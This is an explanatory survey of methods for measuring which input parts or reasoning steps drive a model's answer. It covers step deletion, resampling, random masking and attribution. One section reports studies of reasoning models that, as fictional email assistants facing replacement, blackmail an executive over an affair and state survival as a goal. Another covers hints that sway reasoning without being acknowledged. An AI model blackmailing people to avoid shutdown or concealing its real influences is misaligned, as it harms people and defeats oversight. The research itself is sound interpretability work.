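If an experimenter deletes a step from a model's written reasoning, the model can write it again, whereas a covered part of a photograph stays covered. Suppose an experimenter deletes "so the train takes three hours" and lets the model continue. If the model works out the three hours again two sentences later, its answer won't change, even if it needed that figure to answer.

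The result of removing a step depends on what the experimenter does with the text after it. If the experimenter keeps that text, later steps may repeat or imply the missing one. Deleting the text and making the model answer immediately removes much more than one step. If the experimenter deletes the text but lets the model continue writing, the model may restore the missing step.

### Deleting or changing a single step

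*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted single steps and kept the rest. The model could still recover the right answer from the remaining steps when an important one was deleted. The study attributes this to redundancy, which also complicated Yuan and colleagues' experiments on documents that repeat a fact.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports similarly small losses when a range of models were given solutions with missing steps. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 92 to 89 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 98. With scores this high, the models may have been solving the problems from the question alone, in which case removing a step could not have lowered their accuracy.

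In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The new answer was wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K (school maths problems), 22.3 per cent on MMLU (exam questions) and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning tasks). Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its written steps when the task is hard for it.

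They had changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false claims on other tasks, so they also ran the missing combinations. False claims led to wrong answers in only 6.5 per cent of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. They attribute almost all the variation to the task. But false claims had led to wrong answers in at most about 24 per cent of cases on the same arithmetic, so the kind of change seems to matter there too. Continuing from the unaltered step as a further control would show how many of the errors would have happened anyway.

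When the answer stays right, it is hard to tell whether the model ignored the changed step or corrected it. The difference matters because a model that corrects a step must have taken it into account. Jia and Mu had another language model judge which of the two Gemma had done, and the share it classed as ignored ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on the judge's instructions.

### When the solution states its own answer

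Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a simpler reason why some steps look important. Worked solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia gave models the question and a finished solution, and asked for the answer. In one third of the solution at a time, Garcia corrupted the steps by swapping operators and raising numbers by one. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights:

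| Part corrupted | With the answer line (100 problems) | Without the answer line (300 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the score by 76 points when the answer line was left in place, but by 4 points when only that line was removed. Garcia also reports the 76-point drop for the matched set of 300 problems. With the answer line removed, corrupting the middle third had a slightly larger effect than corrupting the last third. An experimenter who saw only the 76-point drop might conclude that the decisive calculation comes at the end.

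Garcia then kept all the steps correct and changed only the stated answer. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong stated answer 63 per cent of the time. In the opposite test, with corrupted steps and a correct answer line, it was right 95 per cent of the time. The position of the answer line also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time when it appeared at the end of the solution, but 2 per cent of the time when it appeared in a heading before the question.

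Larger models followed the wrong line less often. On the same problems with the same wording, Qwen 2.5 models followed it 59 per cent of the time at 7 billion weights, 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion. Size is not the only factor, since Phi-4, which also has 14 billion weights, followed it 30 per cent of the time. The largest Qwen model could also solve 30 per cent of the problems from the question alone, so it needed the supplied solution less.

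These results concern models reading a finished solution. Garcia tested two Qwen models as they wrote their own, stopping them after each step and forcing an answer. Of the problems they eventually solved, they could answer fewer than 5 per cent correctly after the first step. This estimate of early commitment, mentioned earlier, is low partly because it counts only correct answers after a single step. After three steps, the smaller model got 27 per cent of the problems right, about half its final score of 56 per cent.

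Replacing the answer line introduced errors of its own. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B added a minus sign to 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but the model's accuracy on otherwise intact solutions was still only 27 per cent, compared with 61 per cent with the original line. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are easier to interpret, since its accuracy hardly changed when the line was removed.

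Garcia proposes three controls for any study that corrupts reasoning:

1. Test the model on the question alone. If the reasoning doesn't clearly raise accuracy, the effect of corrupting it says little.
2. Record where the text states the final answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, mostly on arithmetic solutions with an explicit answer line. Garcia describes the GSM8K experiment as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' corruption test, but in that test the model continued writing after the mistake and had to state its own conclusion, so it had no answer line to copy.

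### Letting the model write the replacement

Editing reasoning by hand also puts words into the text that the model might never have written, so the input may be off-distribution. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the passage again from a chosen point, many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure the importance of single sentences:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
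2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the experiments with shortened texts:

importance = sum over all answers *a* of *p*_without(*a*) × log[*p*_without(*a*) / *p*_with(*a*)]

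Here *p*_with is the share of runs that reach a given answer when the original sentence is present, and *p*_without is the share when the model has written something different in its place. Suppose 90 per cent of runs answer "19" and 10 per cent answer "20" with the sentence, but 40 per cent answer "19" and 60 per cent answer "20" without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.1), or about 0.75 with natural logarithms.

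The third step matters because a model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase. If 60 of the 100 replacements in the example mean the same as the original, they will lead to "19" about 90 per cent of the time. Including them brings the overall share for "19" to 70 per cent and lowers the importance to about 0.15.

To decide which replacements differ in meaning, Bogdan and colleagues used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. Replacements with a similarity below 0.8 counted as different. They chose 0.8 because it was the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data, but a median threshold would class about half the pairs as different even if almost all the replacements were paraphrases. Reporting the importance at several thresholds, and reading some of the pairs near each one, would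 show how much the choice of threshold matters.

They applied the method to 20 reasoning texts by a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights, one right and one wrong for each of ten maths problems. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the right answer, 19. After that sentence, the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had chosen a better method but not yet carried it out.

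Across the 20 texts, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance than those that recalled facts or calculated. Calculations had ranked highest when importance was measured with forced answers. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. Once the model has written a plan to convert the number to decimal, it will probably do the conversion even if the experimenter deletes the conversion's first line.

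*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that needs no similarity threshold. It is the share of continuations that reach the original answer from just after a step, minus the share that do so from just before it. In the example above, this would be 90 − 70, or 20 percentage points, because paraphrases of the step are not excluded. Du and colleagues compare a step with whatever the model would typically have written there, while Bogdan and colleagues compare it only with steps that have a different meaning.

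Their measure also shows whether a step made the answer more or less likely, which the divergence does not. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. The second time, when it was checking the position of one point, that chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that noise in the data would allow.

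### When the removed idea comes back

Replacing one sentence doesn't stop the model from expressing the same idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is how many times they have to resample before its content stays away:

1. Cut the reasoning before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
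3. If the similarity is above the threshold, cut again before that sentence and let the model continue from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Macar and colleagues also change the importance formula so that *p*_without counts only runs in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears anywhere in the rest of the reasoning. They call this version counterfactual++ importance.

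Macar and colleagues used both measures on a test scenario by Lynch and co-workers in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe and replace it at 5 p.m., and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the team took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

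Some of these texts contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. For an even choice between two outcomes, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points, but chance alone would make two sets of 100 identical runs differ by about 0.01 on average. The measurement therefore gives no sign that these statements affected the decision. Inserting more of them also hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

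The threat of being wiped may still have influenced the model. The emails announcing it were still in the prompt, so the model could respond to the threat without stating a wish to survive. This is the earlier case in which either of two cues is enough on its own. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation drives current models.

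Sentences that contained plans, such as a proposal to tell the executive that his affair would come out, had higher counterfactual++ importance than other kinds of sentence. With the simpler formula, all kinds scored about the same, so the difference depends on counting only the runs in which the idea never returned.

That selection can create an effect. Suppose 50 of 100 continuations end in blackmail, and all 50 state the plan first. Of the other 50, ten state the plan and then reject it. Keeping only the continuations without the plan leaves 40, none of which ends in blackmail. The selection has removed every continuation that ends in blackmail, so the rate falls from 50 per cent to zero even if the model had settled on blackmail before writing the plan. The high score for plans is therefore weaker evidence than the low score for statements about survival, since the selection could easily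 exaggerate an effect but is less likely to hide one.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

The same study compared ways of adding a sentence to the reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative, any of which might discourage blackmail. They wrote some by hand and took others from a different model or from the same model in another context. They got the rest by resampling, which meant having the model write many possible next sentences at that point and keeping those with the intended meaning.

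The first three kinds hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some types of sentence they eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues' explanation is that a model may treat a sentence that doesn't fit its earlier text as a mistake, and then ignore or overwrite it.

The immediate effects were less clear-cut. A language model judged whether the text just after the insertion ignored it, acknowledged it or changed the plan:

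| Source of the sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Changed plan, blackmail | Ignored, maths | Changed plan, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences least often, but they changed the plan only slightly more often after a resampled sentence than after a handwritten one. On maths problems, they ignored resampled sentences most often. Resampling may therefore be better only for some kinds of task.

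Selecting sentences by meaning can also select for other properties, such as specificity. One handwritten sentence is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", follows the idea that someone might use a stolen passcode. Both express doubt, but the second identifies a weakness in the plan. Its greater effect could come from being specific rather than from being the model's own wording. Handwritten sentences with the same specific objection would help separate the two explanations.

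The selection may also affect the positions of the sentences. A model is more likely to produce a doubtful sentence where its answer is already uncertain, and small changes to the text have more effect there. A fair comparison has to use the same positions for both kinds of sentence.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints shows what resampling adds to the simpler tests. They gave a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they chose one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they took these steps:

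1. Keep the first *i* sentences of the text written under the hint.
2. Place them after the same question, with the hint removed.
3. Let the model continue from there 100 times, and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every value of *i*, from the first sentence to the last.

As Macar and colleagues transplanted more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, even though it could no longer see the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused most of the change. They call this nudged reasoning. In their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often introduces such a check, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

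This experiment combines a cut-off test, which varies *i*, with a removal test, which takes the hint out of the prompt. Together, the two changes isolate the influence that the hint has already had on the text. If the experimenters had only cut the text, the hint would have remained in the prompt and could have influenced every continuation. Removing the hint and starting again would also have discarded everything the model wrote because of it. Wang and Lu's swaps inside an image classifier similarly remove a cue at its original position after its influence has begun to spread.

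However, part of the rise would have occurred without any hint. All 40 texts end with the hinted answer, so a model that receives nearly the whole text will usually give that answer. A useful control would transplant texts that end in the same wrong answer but were written without a hint. If the share rises just as gradually for those, the gradual rise comes from how this model reaches wrong answers, not from hints. The reverse transplant, placing text written without the hint after a prompt that contains it, would measure the hint's direct influence on the continuation.

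The selection of questions also limits how widely the result applies. Macar and colleagues note that hints usually fail to change a model's answer, but the 40 questions are ones where the hint did change it.

### The number of runs and the noise

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The texts in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, one text needs about 14,400 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as the text, that is about 30 million tokens.

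Using fewer runs makes the results noisier. Du and colleagues used 50 per step, which gives the difference between two neighbouring steps a standard error of 10 percentage points when about half the continuations reach the original answer. If 300 steps had no real effect, testing each at the 5 per cent level would still flag about 15 of them. The similarity filter adds more noise by discarding runs. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original.

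To reduce false alarms, Du and colleagues looked for points where the share of matching answers jumps from one stable level to another. They counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the share by more than 10 points. Such steps were relatively rare. This rule suits reasoning that depends on a few sentences, like the geometry example, but it would miss a hint that adds one or two points per sentence.

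Another way to save runs is to spread them over many texts. Macar and colleagues did this in a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. One group, reminders that the question is only whether to interview the person, raised the share of "yes" decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. The design measures the typical effect of a kind of sentence, but not the role of one sentence in one text.

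It also showed that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a "no" decision 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already made that decision likely. The answer line can determine the result when a model reads a finished solution, as in Garcia's results, but it mostly reflects the earlier reasoning when the model writes its own.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out another limitation, which more runs would not remove. Resampling estimates what a piece of reasoning leads to, but not how much better the model does with it than without it. If 80 per cent of continuations from a given point are right, the text so far may have helped a lot, or the model may get 80 per cent of fresh attempts right anyway. Running the model from the question alone, with the same limit on length, would distinguish these cases.

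*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes avoiding most of the computation by training small probes to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations, so that only the training examples need resampling. But a probe trained on resampling scores can also reproduce their errors, including those caused by a poorly chosen similarity threshold.

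## Masking at random and reading the cues from the results

Most of the experiments so far tested only cues that someone already suspected. Jalali and colleagues add that researchers who choose the masks may confirm what they already believe, and that editing a body part out of a film takes a lot of work. The experimenter can instead hide random parts of the input on every trial and work out afterwards which parts mattered.

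### Opening windows at random

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, used this idea to study how people recognise faces. It grew out of classification images, an older method in which researchers add random noise to a picture and compare the noise that preceded different answers. The bubbles method works as follows:

1. Cover the whole picture or film with plain grey.
2. Open soft-edged windows, the "bubbles", at random places or moments.
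3. Ask for the answer and record whether it is right.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times with new windows.
5. Add up the masks from the correct trials and subtract those from the incorrect ones.
6. Shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the trials many times, and compare the real result with the shuffled ones.

Jalali and colleagues give a formula for the second step and another for the fifth. The first combines all the windows on one trial:

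visibility at a point = 1 − (1 − *w*₁) × (1 − *w*₂) × … × (1 − *w*ₙ)

Each *w* is how far one window is open at that point, from 1 at its centre to almost 0 far away. Where two half-open windows overlap, visibility is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the film appears there at three quarters of its normal contrast. The second formula gives each point a score:

score of a point = sum of its visibility on correct trials − sum of its visibility on incorrect trials

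This invented example has four regions and eight trials. For simplicity, each region is either fully visible (1) or hidden (0).

| Trial | Racket | Trunk | Legs | Background | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
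| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| **Score** | **4** | **0** | **0** | **0** | |

The racket scores 4 because the model answered correctly in every trial that showed it. To judge whether that could be luck, the experimenter runs a permutation test, the sixth step above. Three wrong answers can be distributed over eight trials in 56 ways. Across all of them, a region's average score is 1, since right answers outnumber wrong ones, and the standard deviation is 1.46. The racket is therefore about 2 standard deviations above average, and the other regions are 0.7 standard deviations below.

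The racket scores 4 in four of the 56 arrangements (7 per cent), but at least one of the four regions scores 4 in 16 of them (29 per cent). An experimenter who had no particular region in mind beforehand has to use the second figure, so eight trials are far too few to single out the racket.

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used a slightly different score, dividing the sum of the masks from correct trials by the sum of all masks. In the example, that gives 1.0 for the racket and 0.5 for each other region, compared with an overall accuracy of 0.625. They showed the same ten faces to three groups of 15 students, with each group judging identity, gender or expression. The useful regions of fine detail were the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, one eye for gender and the mouth for expression.

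They also ran the test on a program that compared each masked face with stored pictures, to find where the pictures differed most between the answers. The program's maps only partly matched the students' maps. The same masks can therefore measure either availability or reliance, depending on who or what gives the answers.

### Tennis players and the ball's flight

Jalali and colleagues (2018) applied the method to film of tennis serves and forehand ground strokes. They tested 15 novices and 15 competitive players, the latter mostly at club level. The film ran from 0.8 s before contact to 0.2 s after it, and a deadline pushed participants to predict the direction early. For each type of stroke, participants watched 24 clips 16 times each, with new windows every time.

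In one session, the windows revealed the whole picture at random moments. For ground strokes, the useful information fell between about 0.05 s before contact and 0.1 s after it. In another session, the windows stayed in fixed places throughout the clip, and the useful area for ground strokes covered the racket, arm and head at the moment of contact. Jalali and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ball's early path, and suggest that the head helped because the filmed players followed the ball with their eyes. Their results for serves support the ball-path explanation, since the side of the picture the ball went toward mattered more.

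They tested the maps for the whole group with another kind of permutation test. At each point, they divided the average score across people by its standard error, which gives a *t*-value. If nothing in the film helped, positive and negative scores should be equally likely, so they reversed the sign of randomly chosen people's entire maps and recalculated the *t*-values. After 1,999 repetitions, they counted a point as significant if its original *t*-value exceeded the largest *t*-value in the recalculated map in 95 per cent of the repetitions. Comparing each point with the largest value accounts for the number of points tested, as the 29 per cent did in the toy example.

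They used the same repetitions to test clusters, which are groups of neighbouring points with high *t*-values. Cluster tests are better at finding a weak effect spread over many frames. However, a significant cluster only shows that some part of it contains useful information, not that every frame does.

The 2018 result does not show that people read the stroke before contact, because soft windows blur the map. In *Troubles with bubbles*, Murray and Gold (2004) prove that for a viewer who adds up evidence linearly, the map shows the useful evidence blurred twice by the shape of the window. The windows in the tennis study had a standard deviation of 25 ms, so blurring twice gives a standard deviation of about 35 ms. Even if the only useful frame were the one at contact, the map at 50 ms before contact would still be at about 37 per cent of its peak.

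Smaller windows reduce the smear, but they can miss cues that extend over time. When Jalali and colleagues simulated a viewer who needed to see two separate moments to answer well, small windows produced a weaker signal than large ones.

### What remains when the film stops at contact

In 2019, Jalali and colleagues ended every clip at contact, so any information the players used had to come from before the ball's flight. They ran one experiment with windows in time and another with windows in space, with 34 skilled players in each.

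The timing experiment found a significant cluster over the last 0.083 s before contact (*p* = 0.013), although no single frame was significant on its own. Players who predicted more accurately had higher scores in those frames. This is good evidence that skilled players use the opponent's movement just before the stroke.

The location experiment was much less convincing. It also produced a significant cluster, but most of it lay away from where the opponent stood at contact. At best, that area had overlapped with the opponent's body early in the clip, when the timing experiment had found nothing useful. The scores there were no higher for the better players. Jalali and colleagues therefore suspect that much or all of the cluster was a false positive. A smaller area over the opponent's body showed the expected link with accuracy, but it was not significant.

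The result was weak partly because the task was very hard. Even with no masks, players predicted the direction correctly only 63 per cent of the time. Suppose all the useful information were in one place, which the windows revealed on half of a player's 384 trials. Accuracy would be 63 per cent on those trials and 50 per cent on the rest, a difference of 13 points with a standard error of 5 points. For someone who could reach 90 per cent, the difference would be 40 points. Jalali and colleagues say the method works best when people are right about 75 per cent of the time. The location experiment also involved searching a picture of 240,000 pixels, compared with 96 frames in the timing experiment.

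Random masking revealed fewer cues in this study than masking chosen cues had in earlier work. Earlier studies with fixed cut-offs showed that experts could predict ground strokes 120 ms before contact, and masking the arm and racket had made predictions worse. Neither the timing cue nor the arm-and-racket cue appeared in the 2019 maps. Apart from the difficulty of the clips, one explanation Jalali and colleagues suggest is that players may need to follow a movement for some time, or combine two separate moments, which short random windows rarely allow.

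### When the windows change how people look

In the third session of the 2018 study, small windows opened briefly at random places. On the resulting map, the area around the point of contact appeared useful from about 0.6 to 0.1 s before the stroke. But for most of that time, the area showed only a plain backdrop, because the player had not yet arrived. Jalali and colleagues think an early window there drew people's attention to the place, so they were better prepared when a later window revealed the ball. The researchers tentatively recommend using windows in time or in space, but not both at once.

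Murray and Gold showed that windows can also change which cues people rely on. Their task used four discs, each with a notch cut out and turned slightly to make a "fat" or a "thin" pattern. In one condition, all the notches faced the same way, and any one disc was enough to tell the patterns apart. In earlier experiments, where the whole pattern was visible under random noise, all eight observers relied on a single disc. The three people who saw it through windows used two or three discs, apparently because they relied on whichever were visible.

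A bubbles map can therefore include cues that people can use but normally ignore. The experiment where goalkeepers saw only the kicker's hips has the same limitation. Murray and Gold suggest slightly raising and lowering the contrast at random across the whole picture instead, so that nothing disappears. Gosselin and Schyns defended their method, but Murray and Gold maintained their objections in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004).

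A model with fixed weights can't change how it uses cues over a series of trials. But each masked input may still be off-distribution, and random masks usually hide far more of the input than a mask over a single cue does.

### Averaging and fitting masks for a model

An experimenter can use the score a model returns for each masked input instead of recording only whether its answer was right. Petsiuk and co-workers introduced RISE, which does this for images, in 2018. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes RISE as running the classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image, multiplying each mask by the resulting score, and adding up the weighted masks. If all regions are visible equally often, the sum ranks regions by the average score of the masks that show them.

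LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) instead fits a simple model that predicts the score based on which regions are visible, and uses the fitted weights as the explanation.

Averaging and a linear fit can disagree when there are few masks. Suppose a dog classifier scores 0.9 when the dog's face is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, and a ball in the same picture has no effect on the score. Of eight random masks, four show the face. The ball is visible in three of those four and in one of the other four. The average score is then 0.70 with the ball visible and 0.30 without it, so the ball seems to matter. A linear fit to the same eight results gives the face a weight of 0.8 and the ball a weight of zero. With thousands of masks, the face and the ball would appear together about as often as chance predicts, and the average scores with and without the ball would be nearly equal.

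Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the linear fit to language models that answer questions from a document. They delete a random selection of sentences, calculate the probability that the model would still write its original answer, and repeat. Then they fit this equation:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, *v* is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w* is the sentence's importance. The left-hand side replaces plain *p* because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value.

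In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. There were far more unknown weights than results, so many different sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite chooses among them using LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often the case. In the example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

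ContextCite tested its method on three datasets with two language models. It measured how much the probability of the answer fell when the highest-ranked sentences were deleted, and how well the weights predicted the effect of new random deletions. With 32 runs, the method consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time.

### Cues that work together

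A linear fit has trouble with the two models from the earlier section on hiding and showing parts, one that needs either of two cues and one that needs both. If each cue is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other, the best linear fits are:

| | Actual score | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* |
| Both cues are needed | *ab* | −0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* |

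Random masking finds both cues even when either is enough, whereas hiding one at a time would find neither. But the weights are the same whether either cue is enough or both are needed, so you can't tell from them how the cues combine. For that, the fit needs a separate term for the pair, which would be −1 when either is enough and +1 when both are needed.

Each cue also gets only half the weight a single decisive cue would get. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of split when they ran ContextCite with 128 random deletions on documents that state a fact more than once. The passage marked as evidence scored about a third as high as it did when the fact had no copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally would. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 runs, so 32 runs may be too few for some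 documents.

Newer methods look for combinations directly. *SPEX* (2025) searches the results of random masks for the few combinations that matter, without testing each one. In a context of 128 sentences, it picked out the three that people had marked as jointly important. But it needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

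Their own method needs roughly a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a group of cues matters jointly, smaller groups of the same cues usually matter too. They fit a series of small decision trees to the masked results, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and read the important combinations from the trees. They judge the fit by how well it predicts the model's output under new masks:

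*R*² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared differences from the average output)

A perfect prediction scores 1. The linear fits in the table score 0.67, and adding the term for the pair would raise their score to 1. On four datasets of text and images, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate by this measure than a linear fit. The gap grew with the number of masks, because the linear fit stopped improving. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks for an input with *n* parts, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 parts.

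For long inputs, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting every single token without a separate run for each. They turn tokens partly down in random combinations and use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The number of runs depends on the permitted error *ε* and not on the length of the text:

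number of runs ∝ √log(1/*ε*) / *ε*

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore takes about 2.3 times as many runs. The guarantee holds only if a model's response to small changes predicts its response to a full deletion closely enough. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The method also requires access to the model's internals. Because it estimates the effects of removing cues, it still assigns zero to each of two cues when either alone is enough to produce the same output.

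### Searching with random masks, testing with chosen ones

Random and chosen masks have different strengths:

| | Chosen masks | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for one input | One per suspected cue or group | From 32 to about 20,000 in the studies above |
| Resolution | As fine as the outline of the cue | Limited by the size of the windows or parts |
| Unsuspected cues | Missed | Found if the windows suit them |
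| Combinations of cues | Only those the experimenter tests | Only if the analysis includes them |
| Rest of the input | Visible | Partly hidden |

The last row means that the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A chosen mask measures whether a cue matters when everything else is available, while random masks measure how much it matters on average when other parts are missing too. (Shapley values, which the next section covers, average over missing parts in another way.)

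If there are only a few suspects and they are easy to outline, chosen masks are the simpler option. Random masks are more useful for finding candidates when nobody knows where to look. The highest-scoring region in a random map is probably there partly by luck, so its score will tend to overstate its effect. It therefore needs a separate test on new examples:

1. Divide the examples into two sets before running anything.
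2. Apply random masks to the first set, with at least two window sizes.
3. Shuffle the scores among the masks of each example, and keep the regions that stand out after correcting for the number of regions.
4. Look at these regions and decide which nameable cue each one contains.
5. On the second set, hide each cue alone and together with the other candidates, and compare the results with masks of the same size elsewhere.

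Shuffling within each example matters because some inputs score higher than others under any mask. The two sets should also contain different images or documents.

In a follow-up test of this kind in their 2001 study, Gosselin and Schyns compared whole faces with faces that showed only the useful regions or only the others. People did about as well with the useful regions as with the whole face, and much worse with the rest. Murray and Gold object that the useful regions had more contrast alone than in the whole faces, because all three kinds of picture were adjusted to the same total contrast. They add that people might normally use only one or two of several interchangeable features, and would then do equally well with the useful regions and the whole face. Showing the useful regions alone measures their isolation effect, so the fifth step above hides them instead.

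In the 2018 tennis study, for example, the results suggested the opponent's head as a possible cue, though nobody had planned to test it. A follow-up experiment could use new clips that show the ball's full flight, masking the head in some and an equally large patch of background in others. If players predicted equally well in both, they would not need to see the head when they can see the ball. They might still use the head when the ball's path is hidden, which could be tested with clips that mask both the head and the path.

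## How masking compares with attribution methods

Masking one region at a time requires one model run per region. Some attribution methods score every pixel or word after a single forward and backward pass through the network. Others, such as RISE, LIME and ContextCite, use random masks. Depending on how a method calculates its scores, a high score may not be evidence that the model relies on that part of the input, though people often treat it as such.

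### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes when one input number changes slightly:

gradient for input *i* = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

If making a pixel 0.01 brighter raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is about 3. Software computes the gradients for all the pixels at once by working backwards from the output through the layers. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that masking every pixel in turn can take several hours per image. A word can't change by 0.01, so researchers working with text take the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent the word inside the model.

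Gradients describe only small changes. Suppose a classifier's score for a brand rises from 0 to 1 as the logo's brightness goes from 0 to 0.3, then stays at 1 above that, an effect researchers call saturation. For a logo with a brightness of 0.9, the gradient is zero because making the logo slightly darker doesn't change the score, but blacking it out lowers the score from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

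Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and co-workers introduced in 2017, deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, usually a black image, to the real input *x*:

integrated gradient for input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

In practice, the experimenter makes perhaps 50 images between the black baseline and the original, averages their gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the original and the baseline. In the logo example, the gradient is 3.33 along the first third of the path and zero after that, so the average is 1.11. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 1, the same as the removal effect.

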